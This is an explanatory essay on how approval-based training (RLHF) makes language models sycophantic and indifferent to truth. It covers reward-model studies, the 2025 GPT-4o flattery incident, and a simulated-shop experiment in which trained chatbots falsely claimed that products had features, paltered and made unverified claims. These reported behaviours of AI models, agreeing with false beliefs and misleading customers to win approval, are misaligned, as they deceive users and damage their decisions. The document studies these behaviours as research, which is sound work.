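β is the strength of the optimisation, and a larger penalty for change means a smaller β. Z is the sum of old probability × e^(β × reward) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result.

Now take a request in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share that agreed before training. Let A be the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing replies, and C the same average among the corrections. Adding up the new probabilities gives:

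new share that agrees = p × A ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

Subtracting the old share p from this leaves:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ Z

Everything in the last formula except A − C is positive as long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't. Agreement therefore grows exactly when A is larger than C, that is, when the agreeing replies have the higher average exponential weight.

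Suppose a model agrees with a customer's false belief about 5G in 40% of its replies. The reward model gives every agreeing reply 1.0 and every correction 0.5, and β is 2. Then A is e² (about 7.39) and C is e¹ (about 2.72). The new share of agreeing replies is 0.4 × 7.39 ÷ (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72), or about 64%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.5 means that raters chose the agreeing reply about 62% of the time, so a modest majority among raters was enough to make a model that usually corrected the customer agree most of the time.

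Stronger optimisation continues the process, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap). With the same gap of 0.5:

| β | Agreement, starting from 40% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 83% | 7% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident in its knowledge hardly changes, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. The right-hand column supports this for weak optimisation, but with enough optimisation, even a model that almost never agreed at first ends up agreeing most of the time.

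The condition concerns the average of e^(β × reward), which can favor a different kind of reply than the average reward does, because the exponential gives extra weight to the best replies. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. If agreement starts at 40% of replies, training raises it to 41% when β is 0.1 but lowers it to about 10% when β is 1, because the larger β gives the excellent corrections much more weight. Similarly, a few very appealing sycophantic replies could raise agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward.

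For a similar reason, counting how often raters choose agreement does not show whether agreeing replies or corrections will have the higher average reward. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet agreeing replies have a slightly lower average score, because the Bradley–Terry formula assigns a very low score to a reply that loses so often. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correction. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing replies and corrections.

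### How often do reward models favour agreement?

The mathematics doesn't show how common such gaps are. Shapira and colleagues measured them using questions published by Sharma's team, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the one the model has given. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

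The three reward models gave corrections a higher average score than supportive replies on roughly 60–70% of the questions, and a lower one on the rest. The proportions were similar for all three, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Training with a judge that usually favours correction will reduce sycophancy on most questions but increase it on the others, so approval training doesn't simply reward agreement.

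The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N, which draws N replies to the same question and keeps the highest-scoring one. Larger values of N produced more sycophantic replies where agreement had the higher average score, and fewer where correction did. In a separate comparison of two existing open models, the one trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the one it started from, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for a general trend.

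The figure of 30–40% is rough, partly because the two sets of replies came from different instructions. The supportive replies may also have sounded warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to this style. The user also suggests the correct answer in about a fifth of the listed questions. On those questions both sets should confirm the user's answer, so a false belief can't explain any gap between them. The reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, were also much smaller than those that large developers use.

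Sharma and colleagues tested a commercial reward model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, a program picked a sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. The reward model scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that must reflect a preference for detail, since the bare correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time.

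Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must have contributed too.

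### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change to the judge visibly affected hundreds of millions of people. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

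Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

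This could happen without any part of the reward getting worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives corrections 1.0 and agreement 0.6, while thumbs ratings give corrections 0.2 and agreement 1.0. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, corrections score 0.84 and agreement 0.68. If its share falls to 60%, corrections score 0.68 and agreement 0.76. Agreement now scores higher, so by the formula above, training that used to reduce agreement now increases it.

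OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not publish tests that separated these effects, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also noted that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

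The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Since the reward and the trial both relied on users' approval, the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

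According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI then scored replies for sycophancy and made the score part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used the same grader for training and for these tests. If it did, the scores could have fallen partly because the models learned to flatter in ways the grader misses.

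Tests by other researchers suggest that the differences between models are real. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom. Developers can evidently produce capable models that rarely agree when they shouldn't, even when a message invites it.

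### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that works on the reward and leaves the ratings as they are. For requests that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every agreeing reply. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is:

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(A ÷ C)

If C is already at least as large as A, no penalty is needed. In the 5G example, the penalty is ½ × ln(e² ÷ e¹), which is 0.5. Agreeing replies then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and the model goes back to agreeing 40% of the time. This penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping the increase. Because a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

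The penalty only prevents training from making the model agree with the customer more often. The 40% of replies that agreed before training remain, and a developer who wants fewer of them needs a larger penalty or a different method. Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is minimal but did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

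The developer's harder problem is identifying which requests contain a false belief and which replies endorse it. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Detecting agreement is fairly easy when someone has already established whether the user's claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a grader this information, and it matched the majority verdict of three people on 275 of 299 replies. But a reply can also endorse a belief by leaving something out or politely declining to challenge it.

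Optimisation magnifies the effect of a detector's mistakes. Suppose that in the 5G example the detector misses one in five agreeing replies, so that 8% of all replies agree with the customer undetected. These still score 1.0, while all other replies score 0.5. With β at 2, overall agreement rises from 40% to 47%, and undetected agreement more than doubles to 19%. With β at 10, overall agreement reaches 95%, nearly all of it undetected. Training with a detector that is right most of the time in tests could therefore make the model's flattery subtler.

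### Choosing a different judge

Another approach is to change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose an agreeing reply because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should apply most strongly when the person who wrote the request also rates the reply, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They therefore conjecture that using raters who did not write the request would produce less sycophantic models.

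The evidence so far is indirect. Chatbot Arena voters' strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, because they vote on replies to their own questions. However, the three datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared also differ in topics, models and instructions. Overall, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were asked to imagine themselves as the user, favoured agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena voters did, but they favoured it much less on those moral claims.

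Independent raters can also lack the knowledge to recognize a mistake. When Sharma and colleagues asked people to compare sycophantic replies with explained corrections, the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many raters are likely to share a belief that many users hold, so hiring more raters would not cancel out the mistake.

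Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing people with AI judges, which removes the raters' need for approval. But whoever writes the judge's instructions can bring back the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

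For each of 20 such values, the researchers then trained one copy of a small Llama model with a guideline that emphasised the value and another with a guideline that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another 20 values, chosen at random, increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The problem therefore lies in particular guidelines, not in AI judging itself.

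### Hiding the user's opinion

A judge can't reward agreement with an opinion it doesn't know about. Tetlock's participants could not move towards their audience's views when they didn't know them. A developer could similarly remove "I think it has 5G" from the request before the judge sees it.

The two customers have opposite beliefs about the same phone, but a judge that sees only the question has to score "yes" the same way for both. If "yes" scores 0.5 more than "no", the reward for agreeing with the customer who expects yes is 0.5, and the reward for agreeing with the other is −0.5. These cancel out, so such a judge cannot teach the model to agree with everybody. It can still favour the wrong answer for both customers if it shares the first customer's mistake.

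Removing the user's opinion from what the judge sees is often difficult. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change, where the question itself contains the belief. A reply that begins "You're right" also reveals the user's view. And if the judge never sees a misconception, it can't tell whether the reply has addressed it, so a reply that answers the question but leaves a dangerous mistake uncorrected would look fine. Developers could use one judge that sees the user's opinion and another that doesn't, and examine the replies they score differently.

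Neither Sharma's team nor Shapira's tested a judge that could not see the user's opinion. In their closest experiment, Sharma and colleagues left the opinion visible but started each conversation that the reward model scored with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant promising to give them. Using the reward model this way to pick replies consistently gave less sycophantic results than using it without the added exchange, but it still performed far worse than a hypothetical judge that always prefers the truth.

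Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This suggests that hiding the user's personal details from a model would reduce sycophancy when it answers, but it doesn't show what hiding them from the judge would do in training.

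### Is a sycophant indifferent to truth?

A perfect sycophant pays close attention to the user's opinion, much as the bluffing clerk does to what customers like to hear. But it is still indifferent to truth, because its answers don't depend on its internal beliefs.

This indifference can be hard to see because users' opinions are correlated with the truth. Suppose a model has accurate beliefs about 200 phones, half of which have 5G, and users guess correctly for 80% of the phones with 5G and 80% of those without it. If the model only repeats their guesses, its answers will have a correlation of 0.6 with its beliefs, which gives a Bullshit Index of 0.4. The model would look fairly truthful even though it never used its beliefs to answer. To detect the indifference, a researcher has to ask about the same phone several times and change only the opinion that the user expresses.

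Sharma and colleagues checked that each assistant could name the poet of a famous poem, then asked for an analysis in a prompt that credited the poem to someone else. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake even though they could name the real poet. For example, they discussed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

Real assistants are only partly like this. Even the largest drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion, up to 27%, left many answers correct. Some changed answers may also be reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence. A model that is unsure whether a phone has 5G should become somewhat more confident if the customer says they have used it on a 5G network. Its internal belief should then change along with its answer. If only the answer changes, the model is following the user instead of the evidence.

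## Does approval training make models disregard what they know?

A chatbot that tells customers what they hope to hear may no longer know the facts, or it may know them and leave them out of its answers. In July 2025, Liang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by comparing what two models believed about products with what they told customers, before and after RLHF. In their simulated online shop, the chatbot sometimes had no information about the feature a customer wanted.

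### A shop assistant before and after RLHF

In each scenario, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a microwave with a quick-start button, and asks the chatbot which of three options has it. The chatbot can see a list of eight features for each option, but the customer can't. The researchers prepared three versions of the list for the cheapest option. One showed that the product had the feature, one showed that it didn't, and one left the feature unspecified. They chose the cheapest option because a yes about it would please the customer most. Another language model then read each reply and recorded whether the chatbot had claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent, or left the matter uncertain.

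The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small open models from Meta. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had trained them to please a simulated customer who rated the service straight after the conversation. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| Chatbot's list | Claimed present, before → after | Left uncertain, before → after | Claimed absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
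| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the list left the feature unspecified, the original model usually left open whether it was present. The trained model did so less than 10% of the time and mostly claimed the feature was present. It also made this claim about two thirds of the time when the list showed that the feature was absent. Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with unsupported claims rising from 22.3% to 79.1% and false claims from 18.8% to 70.9%.

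As the researchers had predicted, training did more damage when the fact was unknown, but the difference was small (64 percentage points compared with 56). In the Jim experiment, people who had read the facts bullshitted less. Having the facts also helped this model, but only a little.

After training, a customer could rely much less on a yes. Suppose half the products have the feature and the list is always complete. A yes from the original Llama-3-8b would be right 88% of the time, but a yes from the trained model only 59% of the time, which is little better than chance. A no would remain reliable, right 94% of the time before training and 96% after. The trained model rarely said no, but it was evidently still using the list when it did.

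Liang and colleagues call the trained model's behaviour "largely indifferent" to the truth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how closely the model's claims followed the list. The value fell from 0.575 to 0.269. That is a large fall, but "largely indifferent" still seems a little strong, because the trained model said yes 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent.

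The models are also tiny by current standards, and both were trained on a single kind of task. The simulated customer was another model, Llama-3.1-70B. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people assess each of ten scenarios and choose between two shops' chatbots. The simulated customer's choice matched the majority's in all ten. This is good evidence that its ratings predict which replies people would like, though ten scenarios are few and real customers vary more than one model does.

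### How the Bullshit Index works

The results so far compare the chatbot's claims with the facts on its list. The Bullshit Index compares them with its internal beliefs instead. The researchers measured each belief as the probability that the model gave to answering yes when they asked whether the product had the feature. A claim counts as 1 if the model asserts the feature and 0 if it denies it. The index is then:

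Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (average belief for claims of "true" − average belief for claims of "false") ÷ s × √(q × (1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims, s is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true".

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of about 0.354. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the average beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15, and q is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99, and the index is 0.01. Other sets of claims give these results:

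| Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

A consistent liar scores the same as an honest speaker because the index doesn't include the sign of the correlation. Researchers have to check the sign separately to tell the two apart.

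After RLHF, the index in the shop rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers take this as direct evidence of greater indifference to truth.

### Boldness or indifference?

The model that scores 0.35 in the table follows its beliefs perfectly. It asserts every statement it considers at least 20% likely and denies the other one. A customer could reasonably complain about such a low bar, but the model never denies a statement while asserting one it considers less likely. The model that scores 0.86 does, since it denies a statement it considers 80% likely and asserts one it considers 20% likely. The index can therefore make a model look indifferent to the truth when it is only too ready to assert things.

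Lowering the threshold for asserting a claim can raise the index substantially. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it asserts everything above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it lowers the threshold to 0.1, its index is 0.48, even though its beliefs still fully determine its claims. That increase is larger than the one in the shop, so the index alone can't show that RLHF did more than lower the threshold.

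The index can't be calculated for a model that always says yes, because an answer that never changes can't be correlated with anything. Yet such a model is the clearest case of indifference. *The Polite Liar* gives a related example, in which a model is 70% sure of each of 50 answers, gets 35 right and states them all without any doubt. The index can't be calculated there either, because neither the model's confidence nor its stated certainty varies.

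The mathematics of RLHF offers another way to examine the change in the shop. In the idealised formula for sycophancy, training multiplies the odds of a reply by a factor that depends on how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. If the simulated customer rewarded a yes equally whether or not it was true, this factor would be the same for all three versions of the list. For Llama-3-8b, a factor of 16 fits the cases where the feature was absent. The original model said yes 11.8% of the time, which is odds of 0.134. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 2.14, or 68%. The same factor comes close to the other two results as well:

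| Chatbot's list | Said yes before RLHF | Predicted, with odds multiplied by 16 | Said yes after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 99% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 81% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 68% | 67.9% |

For Llama-2-7b, a factor of 10.5 fits about as well. It predicts 97% when the feature is present (actual: 94.5%) and 75% when it is unspecified (actual: 79.1%).

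This is only a rough check, since real training only approximates the formula. But it suggests that RLHF mostly added a strong, uniform push towards yes and left the model's older tendency to follow the list in place. Whether that is boldness or indifference is partly a matter of degree. The model says yes to two thirds of the features that the list rules out, so it barely has a threshold for saying yes.

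The index is least informative when the honest answer is always the same. The researchers also used it on BullshitEval, their own set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. Every scenario in this analysis involved a real drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and the researchers compared whether the model believed the drawback existed with whether its reply disclosed it. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, close to the score for total indifference. As the researchers point out, an ideal model would always disclose the drawback, and such a model would have no score. If a model correctly believed that nearly every drawback existed, its beliefs would barely vary, so a high index would be poor evidence about its honesty.

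### Did the models still know the facts?

Liang and colleagues believe that RLHF left the models' knowledge intact. They describe the trained chatbot as "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. The models' reliable "no" answers support this view, as does the finding that claims increased most for features the model considered unlikely.

However, this way of measuring belief has weaknesses. The researchers' question allowed only yes or no, so the model had to guess when the list left the feature unspecified. They also read each belief from the probability of the answer's first token alone, which they acknowledge may not capture all of the model's uncertainty. And a model that has learned to say yes to customers may also say yes more readily to a researcher, which would raise its measured beliefs along with its claims.

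Tests outside the shop suggest that the model may have lost some knowledge. In one set, Liang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8b whether various texts contained hallucinations. After RLHF in the shop, its accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on answers to questions and from 58% to 51% on summaries. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so the model was not good at this even before the training. The training may also have made it more likely to say yes, which could explain part of the fall.

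That explanation doesn't account for why the trained model also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the version they used, the model chooses between a true and a false statement shown in random order. Training a model to please shoppers therefore seems to have slightly weakened its ability to pick out the truth, or to use what it knew, on unrelated subjects.

### Misleading with true statements

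A reply can mislead a customer without making a false claim about the feature. Liang and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3-mini check replies for empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims, which are confident assertions without evidence. They tested the models in the shop, on BullshitEval and on a set of political questions. All four forms became more common after RLHF:

| | Increase in the shop | Increase on BullshitEval | Increase on political questions |
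|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The increases were much larger in the shop, where the models were trained. The models mostly learned how to talk to these customers, and the habit spread only weakly to other settings.

In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the listed options had one, but the list didn't specify the filter of the cheapest option. The original model named the two with HEPA filters and recommended the cheaper of those two. The trained model recommended the cheapest option on the list as one that "may meet your requirement", and correctly added that it was corded and bagless. Its response left out that the list gave no information about the filter. It also described the vacuum cleaner as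 a popular choice, which nothing on the list supported.

Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable product scored more the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one, up to a maximum of 1. They then estimated how the presence of each form of bullshit changed this score, holding the other three constant:

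| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A loss of 0.89 is close to the difference between buying nothing and buying a product that lacks the required feature. The researchers found no reliable effect for empty rhetoric, or for weasel words after training.

These estimates may exaggerate the harm from the chatbot's wording. The incentive to palter (mislead with true statements) is strongest when the cheapest product lacks the feature the customer wants, and customers are then more likely to make a bad purchase however the chatbot phrases its reply.

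The increase in paltering also complicates the idea that the models became indifferent, because a palterer, like a liar, makes use of the facts.

### How reliable are the labels?

People disagree a great deal about which replies count as bullshit. The researchers had 1,200 people judge 30 replies from BullshitEval, with ten people judging each reply for each form of bullshit. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

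o3-mini matched the majority's verdict on 90% of the replies for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words and 70% for the other two. It matched every verdict on which at least 80% of the people agreed. In a further study, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning before judging its verdicts, and they agreed with it about 90% of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that reading the reasoning probably influenced them.

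The design of the main study may explain some of the disagreement. Participants saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the assistant's private information, so they could not know what a paltering reply had left out. Another problem is that the description of weasel words includes qualifiers such as "might" and "could". A strict judge could therefore count a chatbot's honest expression of doubt, such as "It might have 5G, but the listing doesn't specify", as bullshit.

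For these reasons, the figures for the four forms are weaker evidence than the figures for false claims, which a judge could check against a list.

### Step-by-step reasoning and conflicting interests

Changing a model's instructions can also increase misleading talk, without further training. The researchers tested this on BullshitEval with several commercial and open models, most of them from 2024.

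Instructing models to reason step by step before replying made empty rhetoric and paltering more common across the models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, they rose by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims increased by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning before an answer can expose a lack of evidence, but it also provides more material for a sales pitch. The prompts encouraged sales pitches by giving the models roles such as a salesperson trying to sell a used car with engine misfires.

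In another test, the models had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution pursuing its own interests. All four forms of bullshit increased. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to political questions had a similar effect on some models. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% of replies and paltering from 0% to 19%.

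The index did not change reliably under either instruction, but the scores were already so close to 1 that they could hardly have risen. The results for the four forms suggest that a model's regard for truth depends on both its training and the role its instructions give it. A company that tells a chatbot to protect sales could therefore undo some of the benefit of more careful training.

### Does the indifference come from text prediction?

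Hicks and colleagues, who distinguished soft from hard bullshit, argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that if ChatGPT intends anything, it intends to produce convincing humanlike text. They therefore describe it as "bullshitting even when it says true things". On this view, a model that only predicts text is indifferent to truth even before RLHF, and approval training can at most make the indifference more obvious.

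But text prediction alone doesn't make a model indifferent in the behavioural sense. A text predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 90% will write "yes" about 90% of the time, so its answers loosely follow its beliefs. If it judged the four statements this way, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, its Bullshit Index would be about 0.29 over many repetitions.

The probabilities of a model trained only to predict text can also be quite accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Text prediction had given GPT-4 probabilities that closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

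Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a position between these views. She holds that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that how prone a model is to this depends on how it is built, and that appropriate guardrails can prevent it. Her view fits the evidence better than a single judgment about all language models, because the same Llama models behaved very differently before and after RLHF.

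### Why text prediction still produces errors

Text prediction guarantees some false statements, although it doesn't make a model ignore its beliefs. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. A model that wrote only true statements would give them higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use its probabilities to sort the two. If nothing in the training text makes that sorting possible, the model can't write only true statements. Apart from some small corrections, its error rate in writing must be at least twice its error rate in sorting an equal mix of true and false statements.

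Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects people's names to their dates of birth. A model will read Albert Einstein's birthday many times, but it may read a less famous person's only once, in an obituary. Facts that appear once help estimate how many facts are missing, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear exactly once, about 20% of further questions about birthdays will probably be about people whose birthdays aren't in the sample.

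The theorem turns this into a minimum error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ w − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − d

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and d measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so the model will state a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

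The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the model's errors cannot come from false sources. A model could avoid them by always replying "I don't know", but it would then fit its training text poorly, and d would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors inevitable only in models that have had no training beyond text prediction.

Many of these errors are more like bluffs than mistakes, because the model has no settled belief about the date. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so a model that imitates them learns to state dates without hedging, including dates it has no information about.

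The theorem can account for some unfounded answers, but not the shop chatbot's, because the chatbot had the relevant fact in its instructions and still said yes when the feature was absent. Text prediction can't explain the change from 11.8% to 67.9%, because both versions of the model had the same text-prediction training. Text prediction may help explain why the original model sometimes made false claims, but that model already answered like an assistant, so other training may have contributed.

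### Errors despite knowledge, without approval training

Models also sometimes fail to use their knowledge for reasons unrelated to pleasing people. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions that each model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. The models got some of these questions wrong when the questions appeared in other prompts with an equivalent meaning.

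Models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty. The rate of these confident errors ranged from 9% to 43%, and they occurred both in models trained only to predict text and in models also trained to follow instructions.

To check that the knowledge was there, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make correct answers more likely. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions a model had previously answered correctly, and by less than 8% on questions it had consistently got wrong. The adjustment can only bring out knowledge a model already has, so this difference supports how they sorted the questions.

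A gap between what a model knows and what it answers therefore does not by itself show that approval training caused it. Researchers also have to compare the same model before and after the training, as Liang and colleagues did.

### Does truth affect the reward at all?

*The Polite Liar* (November 2025) directly blames RLHF for models' indifference to truth. According to the paper, RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning an answer earns no more reward for being true. Raters respond to fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. In one example, a chatbot with no access to the time tells a user that it is 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user points out that it can't know this, the chatbot apologises and agrees.

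The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no measurements of rewards. Its claim is too strong as a general account of RLHF. In the data Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured truthful replies, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections above agreement on most questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. Truthful answers often earn a higher reward, though a welcome conclusion or a confident tone can outweigh truthfulness.

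In the simulated shop, however, the claim is very nearly correct. The simulated customer preferred to hear yes and rated the service without seeing the list of features, so it couldn't tell a false yes from a true one. A reward like this would push the model towards yes by the same factor whether or not the feature was there, which is roughly what happened. If the customer had seen the list, a false yes could have lowered the chatbot's rating, and the same training method could have rewarded the chatbot for using what it knew.

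## Do models answer more carefully for a knowledgeable or critical reader?

The shop chatbot learned to bluff while training with a simulated customer who couldn't see the list of features. Suppose that after training, the 5G entry for the cheapest phone is blank and a customer writes, "Does the cheapest phone have 5G? An engineer who knows these phones will check your reply." A human clerk would probably become more careful, as Petrocelli's participants did when they expected well-informed judges and were free not to answer. The chatbot may not become more careful, because it could have learned to bluff without forming any expectations.

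### Expectation and selection

The clerk avoids inventing an answer because an engineer might notice, even if nobody has ever checked the clerk's replies before. The chatbot, by contrast, bluffed many times in training, the simulated customer rated the bluffs highly, and the algorithm made bluffs more likely. This process reinforces whatever earns a reward, whether or not the model anticipates how a reader will react.

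In the idealised formula for RLHF, selection alone multiplies the odds of a bluff by the same factor with and without a warning that an engineer will check the answer, provided raters never treated messages about engineers differently. Suppose the factor is 16, as fitted Llama-3-8b in the shop, and that before RLHF the model bluffed 50% of the time without the warning and 20% with it, because it was imitating people, who write more carefully for engineers. RLHF raises the odds from 1 to 16 without the warning and from 0.25 to 4 with it, so the model now bluffs 94% and 80% of the time. The warning still reduces bluffing, but by 14 percentage points instead of 30.

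If raters had marked bluffs down only when a message mentioned an expert, the same process would have produced a model that is careful with experts but not with other readers.

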